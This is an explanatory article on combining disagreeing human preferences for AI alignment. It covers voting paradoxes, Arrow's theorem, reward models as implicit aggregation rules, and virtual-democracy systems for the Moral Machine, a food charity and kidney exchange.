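# Aggregating disagreeing human preferences into group decisions for AI alignment

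## What it means to combine disagreeing preferences

Preference aggregation means turning the preferences of several people into one decision. Committees, juries and electorates do it whenever they vote, and social choice theorists have studied their procedures since Borda and Condorcet argued about them in eighteenth-century France. The same problem arises when one artificial intelligence (AI) system acts for many people. A hospital's software puts patients in one order, although the doctors would not agree on it. A chatbot gives one answer to a question about assisted dying, although the people who use it, or whose judgements its developers collected to train it, would have wanted different answers. Each system uses some rule to combine the differing opinions into a single output. The developers may have chosen that rule deliberately, or it may be a by-product of their training method.

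### Why people disagree

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a patient who is considering an operation, and 60 of them prefer the reply that recommends it. The split might come from values, if 60 people care more about a longer life and 40 care more about avoiding months of recovery. It might come from beliefs, if 60 people think the operation usually succeeds and 40 think it usually fails. Or all 100 might share the same values and beliefs but pick the worse reply 40% of the time because they are tired or reading too fast. The tally is 60 to 40 in all three cases, but a system should treat it differently in each.

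Noise is the easiest source of disagreement to justify removing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines it as unwanted variation that hides the true label of an item, and names lapses of attention, unclear instructions and mistakes as causes. *Aggregation*, a chapter of Stanford course notes, adds habit, context and fatigue. For instance, doctors' prescribing shifts systematically over the day as they tire. An annotator (a person whose judgements serve as training data) may drift in the same way late in a long session. The aim is to find out what the person would have said with a clear head. Asking again, averaging a person's answers and giving careless annotators less weight all help.

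When people disagree about facts, the group can be right or wrong, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives the classical argument for majority voting. Suppose each member answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, and the members err independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also describes how the result fails. If p is below one half, a large majority is almost surely wrong, and if the members all copy a few opinion leaders, adding more members does not make the majority more accurate. A factual dispute therefore calls for evidence and some attention to who is competent and who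 is repeating others.

Preferences can also rest on false beliefs. The same entry describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. A rule that only counted their preferences would choose the duel, even though no shared estimate of the odds would make both men want to fight.

When people disagree about values, there may be no correct answer for a majority to find. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe a long debate over whether political outcomes should be right or fair. In disputes about values, what matters most is fairness, which includes how much each person's wish counts and what a minority gets. Annotators of chatbot replies also disagree about values. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), they give different weight to factual accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone, and it is a mistake to treat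 those differences as errors.

Telling the sources of disagreement apart is hard, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* acknowledges. Earlier methods treated differences between annotators as noise, but *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model of annotators' competence that is meant to reduce noise while keeping genuine disagreement. Asking the same person the same question twice is a partial test, since careless answers change and convictions mostly stay the same. It doesn't distinguish a conviction about values from a stubborn false belief, which would require showing everyone the same evidence and asking again. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually don't try to separate these sources. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that the standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting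 judgements as noisy readings of one common truth.

### A divided group and its possible winners

A preference profile is the list of every member's preferences over the options. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one group ranking, one choice, or a probability distribution over the options. With two options, the obvious rule is majority vote, in which the option with more votes wins. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority vote is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always counts a switch of votes toward an option in that option's favour.

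With three or more options, there are several ways to make a group choice. One is to look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Another is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it and adds up the points across voters. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A third is to choose the option with the highest total, or utilitarian, welfare, which is the sum of how well off each member would be under that option. This method requires a number for each member's welfare, while the other two need only rankings.

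Suppose 100 people rank three possible answers to the same question, and 51 rank A over B over C while 49 rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49 in head-to-head votes, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count picks B, with 149 points to 102 for A and 49 for C. Both results are correct under their own rules, but choosing A gives 51 people their favourite and 49 their last choice, while choosing B gives 49 people their favourite and 51 their second choice.

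But B wins only because C is on the list, even though nobody ranks C first. Without C, the Borda scores are 51 for A and 49 for B. A's supporters can also make A win by misreporting their rankings. If 48 of them pretend to rank B last, B's score drops to 101 and A wins with 102, although no one has changed their mind about A and B. Critics raised this objection in Borda's own day, and he is said to have replied that he meant his scheme for honest people.

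Rankings also leave out how much people care. The table shows two sets of invented welfare scores, from 0 to 10, for each person and answer. Both sets produce the rankings above.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: each of the 51 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Version 1: each of the 49 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Version 1: total welfare | 510 | 949 | 245 |
| Version 2: each of the 51 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Version 2: each of the 49 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
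| Version 2: total welfare | 902 | 541 | 441 |

In version 1, the majority would hardly notice a move from A to B, while the minority finds A unbearable, and total welfare is higher under B. In version 2, the majority cares a great deal and the minority would be content with anything, and total welfare is higher under A. Ballots that collect only rankings would be identical in the two versions. C cannot have the highest total welfare under any scores, because all 100 people prefer B to it. For a choice between two options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey: when stakes differ, a weighted majority vote maximises total welfare if each person's weight is proportional to their stake. Whether total welfare should be maximised is a separate moral question.

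### Majorities that go in a circle

A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose 40 people rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over A over B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each of the 100 people has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever answer the system gives, at least 60 people prefer the same alternative.

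Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome for a group in this position without the group noticing. If the group votes first on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins. The Borda count avoids the circle and elects B, with 110 points to 105 for A and 85 for C. Counting only first choices elects A.

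If every possible combination of rankings is equally likely, such cycles become probable in large groups, and more so as the number of options rises. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. These results describe hypothetical populations, so finding how often cycles occur in an actual set of human judgements requires measuring those people's preferences.

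### Arrow's theorem

Borda, Condorcet and their successors examined the merits of particular voting rules. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. The standard version has five conditions. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings. It must always return a group ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how the members order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

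Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Head-to-head majority voting satisfies every condition except the one that forbids cycles. The Borda count satisfies every condition except independence. In the example above, the 48 insincere voters reversed the group's order of A and B even though no voter's own order of A and B changed.

The theorem shows that no rule behaves well on every profile people might present. Some profiles cause no trouble; in the group of 51 and 49, head-to-head voting gives the ranking A, B, C. The theorem covers only procedures that take in rankings alone and return a ranking, although a similar result holds for procedures that pick only a winner. Readers have interpreted it differently. The political scientist William Riker took it as a proof that government by the will of the people is incoherent, while Amartya Sen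 took it to show that rankings carry too little information for a satisfactory social decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) repeats a remark that fits Sen's reading, that the theorem is about trying to do too much with too little information.

### What the theorem leaves open

Sometimes people's preferences have enough structure to rule out cycles in majority voting. The standard case is single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite, liking other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm, with hot as his second choice. Warm porridge wins every head-to-head vote. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such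 voters, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

The group of 51 and 49 is also single-peaked, with B in the middle of the line, because nobody ranks B last. The cyclical group is not single-peaked, because each of its three answers is somebody's last choice, so none of them can be in the middle. Chatbot answers may fall on a single scale when people disagree only about length, or about how strict a refusal should be. There is less reason to expect a single scale when annotators weigh accuracy, empathy and tone against each other.

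Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. Each person might grade the options as good, acceptable or poor, and the group could then order them by their median grade. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Using the median also makes some kinds of manipulation less effective. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people's honest ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6. If the group takes the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3, but the median stays at 6 either way. However, if one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", and nobody knows who grades how, the grades hold no more information than rankings do, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

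Welfare numbers have a more serious version of the same weakness. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not by itself escape the impossibility; the measurements must also be comparable between people. In version 2 of the table, A leads B by 902 to 541. If each point on the minority's scale represents five times as much welfare as a point on the majority's, the totals become 2,470 for A and 2,501 for B, so B wins. The numbers themselves don't determine the right exchange rate between the two scales, and Arrow thought that no meaningful rate existed.

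A group can also choose at random, for example by drawing one member by lot and adopting that person's favourite. In the cyclical group, this would select A with probability 40 percent, B with 35 percent and C with 25 percent, so each faction would sometimes get its favourite. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models already produce their answers partly at random, and that if a model always gave the same answer to a controversial question, it would leave out considerations on one side. The drawback is that two people who ask the same question may get opposite advice. That seems tolerable for an opinion on a poem, but much less so for a rule about which requests to refuse.

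Relaxing the ban on cycles a little is less promising. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if only the group's strict preferences must be consistent, and its ties need not be, every rule that becomes available gives the decision to a set of people who each hold a veto.

### How the question reached AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. The most common alignment technique for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers to reflect human preference. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Researchers in computational social choice had held regular workshops since 2006, but few of them had worked on alignment. In December 2023 a group of them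 met with alignment researchers in Berkeley, which led to a paper by Conitzer and colleagues on who should give the feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it. Conitzer and colleagues argue that answering these questions explicitly will lead to fairer systems, better judgement on factual questions and wider acceptance, but they do not measure these benefits.

The choice of rule can change the outcome. In one example with 23 voters, three respectable rules produce three different rankings, each with a different winner. Four voters rank A-B-C, four A-C-B, nine B-C-A, four C-A-B and two C-B-A. The Borda count, which gives options points for their position in each voter's ranking, puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first. Majorities also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranked pairs resolves this cycle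 by dropping the narrowest victory, A over B, and puts B first.

Two years on, the field's reviewers take it as given that developers already use such rules, knowingly or not. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, as an implicit aggregation rule. Much of the theoretical work has gone into identifying that rule, and the usual method for reward models is close to the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues point out two ways in which training a model differs from an election. First, the possible answers are practically unlimited, so annotators compare only a tiny sample and the system has to estimate the rest. Second, what finally matters is how the trained model behaves, and it may not combine opinions fairly even if the reward model does.

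### One model for everyone, or one for each person

Developers who have collected judgements from many people can combine them in two ways. They can pool the judgements and fit a population model, which predicts the same answer for everyone and assigns a single score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. Or they can fit an individual model for each group member, which predicts that person's judgements using a score r(x, f, y) that depends on a description f of the person. They then combine all the members' scores into one, using an aggregation rule W that they choose explicitly. Conitzer and colleagues note that leaving f out of the individual model gives the ordinary reward model.

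Pooling loses information about who said what. If half of a group firmly ranks answer A over B over C and the other half firmly ranks C over B over A, every comparison comes out 50 to 50. The same happens in a second group, where people have no opinion and toss a coin each time. A population model fitted to either group gives all three answers the same score. Individual models with enough data on each person would show two camps in the first group and indifference in the second. A designer might well want to treat those groups differently, for example by offering the camps a choice or by settling on B as a compromise.

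Getting enough data on each person is difficult. Most people will answer few questions, so the model has to predict their other answers from data about them and people like them. If it predicts wrongly, the group decision will count preferences that those people don't hold. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that such a model might simulate any evaluator, so long as the evaluator, the prompt and the possible answers resemble those it was trained on. The developers must also decide whom to simulate, since a sample that overrepresents one faction gives that faction extra votes. Even if the models were perfect, the developers would still have to choose a rule for combining the preferences. In the first example, perfect models of all 100 people would reproduce the rankings of the 51 and the 49 but would not settle the choice between A and B.

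The explicit rule can be applied at several points. In one proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, several human annotators rank the answers to each prompt, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. This requires no models of individual people. In another, individual models score every answer, and a function combines the scores into the reward used in training. A third version skips this training. Each time a user sends a prompt, the language model drafts many answers, simulated members of the population vote on them, and the system returns the winner.

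## Voting with predicted preferences in the Moral Machine and a food charity

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) at Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system they built to settle ethical dilemmas with models of individual people. Their test case was a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which can only choose whom to hit. Ethicists disagree on the right principles for such a choice, so the researchers proposed that the car should act on society's combined opinion when no technical solution or legal rule settles the matter. In this approach, which researchers now call virtual democracy, models predict how absent people would vote on a new case, and a voting rule combines the predictions.

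### Four steps from answers to a decision

The first step is to collect comparisons, which Noothigattu and colleagues took from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a car had to sacrifice one of two groups, and the visitor chose which. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The researchers represent each outcome as 23 numbers that record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, the total number of victims, and the number of each of 20 character types, such as a pregnant woman, a female doctor, or a dog.

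The second step fits a separate model to each person. Person i gets 23 weights, written βᵢ, and the score of an outcome x is βᵢ·x, the sum of its features after each is multiplied by its weight. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model adds random noise to the scores. The chance that person i prefers x to z is Φ(βᵢ·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 50 percent if the two outcomes have the same score, 84 percent if x scores 1 point higher, and 98 percent if x scores 2 points higher. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable.

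Evaluating 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so the third step averages them into one summary model with weights β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N)/N. The summary model's score for any outcome is the mean of the individual models' scores. Choosing the outcome with the highest score would maximise total welfare if the scores measured welfare on a common scale, but they do not. Because the noise has the same size in every model, people with very predictable choices get larger weights than hesitant people, and so influence the average more, whether or not they care more.

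The fourth step applies a voting rule to the summary model's predictions. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest average score always wins, or at least ties for first place, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The Borda count meets these three conditions, and so does Copeland's rule, which counts how many other options each option beats head to head. The proof relies on the summary model describing the population as one noisy ranker. If A scores higher than B, then any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged, so no rule that meets the three conditions can make B the sole winner.

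The theorem makes the choice of voting rule seem unimportant only because averaging people's models has already aggregated their preferences. A single list of weights cannot produce a majority cycle, for example, so if majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the averaged model loses that cycle. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) warn in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that summarizing the models this way may significantly reduce accuracy.

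### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. Using 20 voters and 10 features, they fitted models to the voters' simulated comparisons and checked how often the fitted models chose the same winner among five options as the true weights did. The winners matched 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. Doubling the number of features to 20 lowered the figure for 30 comparisons to 74.6 percent. Moral Machine has 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per person, which means that many different sets of weights would fit the same person's answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too little data for accurate individual models.

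A separate simulation tested the averaging. Given the true weights, the summary model matched a Borda count over the individual models in up to 93.9 percent of cases. But the simulated voters' weights were all drawn from a single cluster, so the simulation had no opposing camps, which are where averaging is most likely to go wrong.

On the real data, the researchers compared the summary model with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the 1.3 million individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods chose the same winner 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the summary model sided with the majority of predicted votes in nearly every two-option dilemma. Both methods use the same fitted models, so the comparison shows how little averaging them changed the results but doesn't test whether their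 predictions were right. The researchers could not repeat their first test on real data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in a new dilemma.

Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledge that visitors may have clicked through the dilemmas without much thought, but they expect much of that noise to cancel out. Another weakness they list is that the features include gender and profession, which many people would not want a car to consider, and leave out the probability and severity of harm. Averaging the individual models cannot fix this, because they all use the same features.

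### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 100 people disagree about a single trade-off, whether a self-driving car should spare pedestrians or its passengers. Sixty put a weight of +1 on sparing the pedestrians, and forty put a weight of −1 on it. The average is +0.2, whereas it would be +1 if all 100 people agreed with the majority. Only the sign of the average affects the choice, so the car spares the pedestrians every time in both cases.

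Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyzed the case of more than one feature. In their model the population consists of two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Suppose 60 percent of people care only about how many lives the car spares, and 40 percent care only about whether the victims were obeying the law. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.6, 0.4). If one outcome is ahead by one unit on lives and the other by two units on lawfulness, the first scores 0.6 and the second 0.8, so the minority gets its preferred outcome. This happens when the outcomes differ much more on the minority's concern than on the majority's.

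Across all disputes, however, the minority wins a smaller share of decisions than its share of the population. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. If the differences between outcomes point in all directions equally often, the minority's share of disputed decisions is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. In the example, a group with 40 percent of the population wins 37 percent of disputed decisions (33.7 degrees out of 90). The table applies the formula of Feffer and colleagues to groups that disagree increasingly often, assuming everyone reports honestly.

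| Comparisons on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 94% | 11% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority loses most of its influence when the conflict is sharpest. Averaging still treats it better than the most familiar alternative, a separate vote on each dilemma, in which the majority would win every dispute at any level of disagreement. The minority does badly under both procedures because it repeatedly faces a larger group with stable views, and neither procedure adjusts for who won last time.

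Dishonest reports can make the outcome worse for the minority. In the example, the majority can claim to dislike lawfulness and report weights of about (0.75, −0.67). The average becomes (0.45, 0), which has the same direction as the majority's true weights, so the minority loses every dispute. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. They also showed that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. No equilibrium exists when the groups are close in size and strongly opposed. For a 40 percent minority, this happens when the groups disagree on about 77 percent of comparisons or more.

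The result about honest voters applies more directly to the Moral Machine data than the result about strategy, because visitors chose between pictures rather than entering weights, and the site was originally meant to study how people judge such cases. Someone who knew that the answers would determine how cars behave, and knew roughly how large each group was, would have a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of the majority would not need to coordinate, since each would gain by exaggerating alone. They simplify by assuming two uniform groups, and they do not measure how closely real respondents fit that assumption.

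They also considered two replacements for the average. One takes the median of each weight separately. No single person can gain by lying about a weight, but if there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median is always the majority's value, so the minority wins no disputes even when everyone is honest. The other draws a person at random and follows that person's weights. A 40 percent minority then prevails in 40 percent of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie. Critics usually object that lotteries leave too much to chance, and this objection is especially strong when the decision is whom a car should kill.

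### Sharing out a sequence of decisions

A minority can also get its share without a lottery if the rule keeps track of who has won before. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, studied such rules for groups that vote repeatedly. In each round, voters name the options they approve of. The basic requirement is that if 40 percent of the voters agree in every round, they should get at least 40 percent of the decisions, rounded down.

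Suppose five people face five decisions, and each time the same three approve one option and the other two approve another. Under majority voting, the three win every decision. Sequential Phragmén, a rule adapted from an 1894 proposal for electing the Swedish parliament, assigns one unit of "load" to each decision and divides it among the winning option's supporters. The option that would leave its supporters with the lowest load wins. The majority wins the first round because its members would carry 1/3 each, while the minority's would carry 1/2. The minority wins the second because another majority win would raise the load of the majority's members to 2/3. The majority wins the third round, the fourth is a tie, and whoever loses the tie wins the fifth, so the majority wins three decisions and the minority two.

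The Method of Equal Shares reaches the same count by giving each voter a budget of one unit of money. Each decision costs one unit in this example, and the supporters of the winning option split the price. The option with the lowest price per supporter wins. The three can afford three decisions at 1/3 each, after which their money is gone and the two decide the rest. The price depends on the number of decisions, so that number must be known in advance. Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's votes on every decision in advance. It gives a voter 1 point for the first decision they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and maximises the total. A three-to-two split scores 8.5, compared with 8.25 for four to one and 6.85 for five majority wins.

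The guarantees differ when a group agrees only some of the time. If 40 percent of the voters agree in half of 100 rounds, Sequential Phragmén ensures that at least 20 decisions have a group member's approval, though possibly a different member's each time. Proportional Approval Voting ensures that at least one member approves of 20 or more decisions. The Method of Equal Shares can fail such a group altogether.

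Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. Because individual respondents had answered so few dilemmas, they fitted one model to each of 197 countries and treated the countries as voters. They also trained a single population model on 100 answers from each country. They generated 100 rounds of 100 options each, and every country approved the option that its model scored highest. The population model made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84 percent of rounds. It mostly followed the largest bloc instead of blending the countries' views in proportion, even though it was trained on equal amounts of data from each. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the worst-off quarter of countries better off.

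This shows that the problem Feffer and colleagues found in averaged weights also arises when developers pool the data. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Countries mostly agree about randomly drawn options, so Chandak and colleagues chose options on which the countries disagreed. They also counted each country equally, whatever its population, and nobody checked the predicted votes against new answers. They call the experiment small and say it does not show that such models are fit for use.

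Choosing the most approved option in each round maximises average satisfaction by definition, so proportional rules usually give up some of it. But on ballots from local, state and federal elections in Colorado and in Shasta County, California, Proportional Approval Voting made the outcomes more equal with almost no loss of average satisfaction. Chandak and colleagues also point to an impossibility theorem which implies that, under every proportional rule in this setting, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

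With self-driving cars, Sequential Phragmén could also make two identical crashes end differently because it was the minority's turn to decide the second time. Balancing influence between groups across the whole fleet does not help the people in the second crash. Taking turns makes more sense when the same people live with all the decisions and no single one is a catastrophe, as when a department hires staff or a charity hands out food.

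### A food charity lets its stakeholders' models vote

The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue passes donated food on to several hundred organisations, such as food pantries and housing authorities. Someone has to decide which of them should receive each donation. In 2017 a team that included several of the Moral Machine researchers began working with the charity to automate this decision. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) named the resulting framework *WeBuildAI*.

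The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the result: donors, organisations that receive food, volunteers who deliver it, and the charity's employees. Kahng and colleagues report that each voter answered roughly 100 comparisons. Each comparison gave the type of donation and seven facts about each of two possible recipients, including the distance from the donor and the time since the recipient's last donation. A model fitted to each voter's answers could rank all the recipients for any new donation. The system combined these predicted rankings with the Borda count.

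The food charity's system avoids several weaknesses of the Moral Machine system. Its voters knew the subject, and each gave about seven times as many answers as a Moral Machine voter. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the models predicted the voters' comparisons with roughly 90 percent accuracy. Because there were few voters and decisions were not emergencies, the system could also consult every voter's model each time instead of relying on a summary.

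The participants could also judge the models that would vote for them, which Moral Machine visitors could not do. *WeBuildAI* reports that they felt confident the models they built represented their beliefs. Confidence is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, since people can approve of a model that gets them wrong, but here the two kinds of evidence agree. *WeBuildAI* also reports that taking part improved both the fairness of the procedure and the distribution of the food, and made participants more aware of how algorithms work. The exercise also exposed inconsistencies in the decisions that the charity's staff had been making. That benefit comes from asking people to state their priorities, and might have appeared even if no model had voted.

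The Borda count treats each donation as a separate election, so it does not rotate influence among voters or guarantee any group a share of the decisions. Voters can still favor rotating food among recipients, because the time since the last donation is one of the seven facts. Chandak and colleagues mention food donation as a use of virtual democracy where proportional voting might help, but they did not test it there.

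### Which voting rules survive wrong predictions

If a model gets one comparison in ten wrong, some of the votes the charity's system counts will differ from those people would have cast. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would still tend to produce the same result as the true votes. They proved that the Borda count does so under certain conditions, but that a large family of other rules does not. This family, which includes Copeland's rule and ranked pairs, consists of the rules that follow the head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking.

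Kahng and colleagues adapt a noise model that Colin Mallows published in 1957. Mallows's model usually assumes one correct ranking, and each voter reports a distorted copy of it. In the adapted version, each voter has their own true ranking, and the machine's prediction is the distorted copy. The probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ lies between 0 and 1. Predictions are almost perfect when φ is near 0, and every ranking is equally likely when φ is 1. With three options and φ = 0.5, the prediction matches the voter's true ranking 38 percent of the time, each of the two rankings with one wrong pair comes up 19 percent of the time, and the complete reverse comes up 5 percent of the time.

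In this model, options close together in a voter's ranking are easily confused, and distant ones rarely are. That seems right for a system that learns from comparisons, since a voter who barely prefers one pantry to another gives it little to learn from. It also explains how prediction errors can overturn a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank pantry A immediately above pantry B, while the other 40 rank B thirty places above A. Suppose also that the models order neighbours correctly 75 percent of the time and distant pairs almost always. They then predict only about 45 of the 60 votes for A correctly, so B wins the predicted vote by 55 to 45, although A wins the true one by 60 to 40. Adding more voters in the same proportions makes the wrong result more certain, because nearly all the errors favour B.

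The Borda count puts B first with both the true and the predicted rankings. If a prediction swaps two neighbouring options in a voter's ranking, each option's score changes by only one point, while each of the other voters gives B thirty more points than A. More generally, predictions may place an option a little too high for one voter and a little too low for another, and these errors tend to cancel over many voters.

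Suppose one option's Borda score per voter exceeds another's by at least 2s. The theorem states that if s is large enough, the chance that the predicted votes reverse their order is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters and ε can be any small positive number chosen in advance. The chance of error therefore shrinks exponentially as voters are added. For this to hold, s must be at least Tκ log κ, where κ describes how far apart the options were in the comparisons used to measure the models' accuracy, and T is a constant that depends on that accuracy and on ε. Kahng and colleagues needed κ because 90 percent accuracy is much harder to achieve on neighbouring options than on options thirty places apart. The theorem does not give T a value, so the charity cannot use it to work out how wide a margin is safe with a few dozen voters. In the researchers' simulations, mistakes became rare very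 quickly as the difference in Borda scores grew, whatever distribution the true preferences came from.

The result is a good reason to prefer the Borda count when votes are predicted, but Kahng and colleagues test only whether each rule gives the same answer on predicted votes as on true ones. A rule that ignored the votes and always chose the same pantry would pass this test perfectly. In the example, the Borda count reliably puts B ahead of A, against the wishes of 60 people out of 100, because 29 other pantries stand between the two in the minority's rankings. Someone who thinks the 60 should prevail will not be reassured that this result is stable.

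The case against majority rules also rests on a constructed example, which shows that they can fail badly but not how often. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared five rules on simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. When the votes clustered around one shared ranking, the Borda count and Copeland's rule gave the most robust winners, and choosing the candidate with the most first-place votes gave the least robust. Copeland's rule belongs to the family of rules that Kahng and colleagues found inadequate. Voters who roughly agree seldom produce the lopsided pattern of the pantry example, so the risk of failure is greatest in divided groups.

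Finally, the theorem assumes that the model's errors are independent across voters and centred on each voter's own ranking. If the seven facts left out something that most stakeholders care about, such as whether a pantry can refrigerate what it receives, the models would all err in the same direction, and the Borda count would add up their errors instead of cancelling them.

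## Modelling how individuals decide who gets a kidney

The Moral Machine system and the food charity both relied on models of how individuals choose, and the Moral Machine models reduced each person to a list of weights. Researchers have tested this approach most closely on the hypothetical question of which of two patients should get a kidney. A partly overlapping group of them started with a single set of weights for everyone and later tried to model how each person reasons.

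### One set of weights for everyone

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. Finding the trades that give the most patients a transplant is computationally hard, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms. Often several sets of trades would help the same number of people. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients each have type B and a donor of type A. The first pair can trade with only one of the others, so one type B patient has to keep waiting.

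In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used survey answers to break such ties. They first asked 100 people online which patient characteristics should count. Respondents mentioned age 80 times (the instructions had given it as an example), health habits such as drinking 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times. A second survey asked 289 people to choose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting patient profiles.

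The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile i a positive score pᵢ and assumes that people choose i over j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1. The same patient with cancer in remission got 0.24, the healthy young heavy drinker 0.10, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. Under the model, 91 percent of people would choose the healthy young patient who rarely drank over the one who drank heavily. Because everyone judged every pair, the scores rank the profiles by how many comparisons each one won, as a Borda count does.

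The adapted algorithm runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants, regardless of the patients' profiles. The second run is limited to solutions that reach this number and selects the one whose patients have the highest total score. The algorithm therefore never reduces the number of transplants to favour patients with higher scores. Freedman and colleagues ruled that out because they had not asked anyone whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

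In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the weights. Every profile had roughly the same chance without the weights, but with them the most popular profile found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The sizes of the scores hardly mattered, since nearly the same patients got kidneys when the researchers kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights between 0.993 and 1. The researchers offered the work as a proof of concept and advised against using these weights in a real exchange, where doctors, patients and donors should have a say.

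A fixed order of profiles also means that a minority view never decides a tie. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) replaced the fixed weights with randomly drawn ones, using the survey to estimate how the weights vary across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws one set of weights from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that pair's donor kidney. This resembles picking a voter at random, except that the weights come from a fitted bell curve and not from an actual person.

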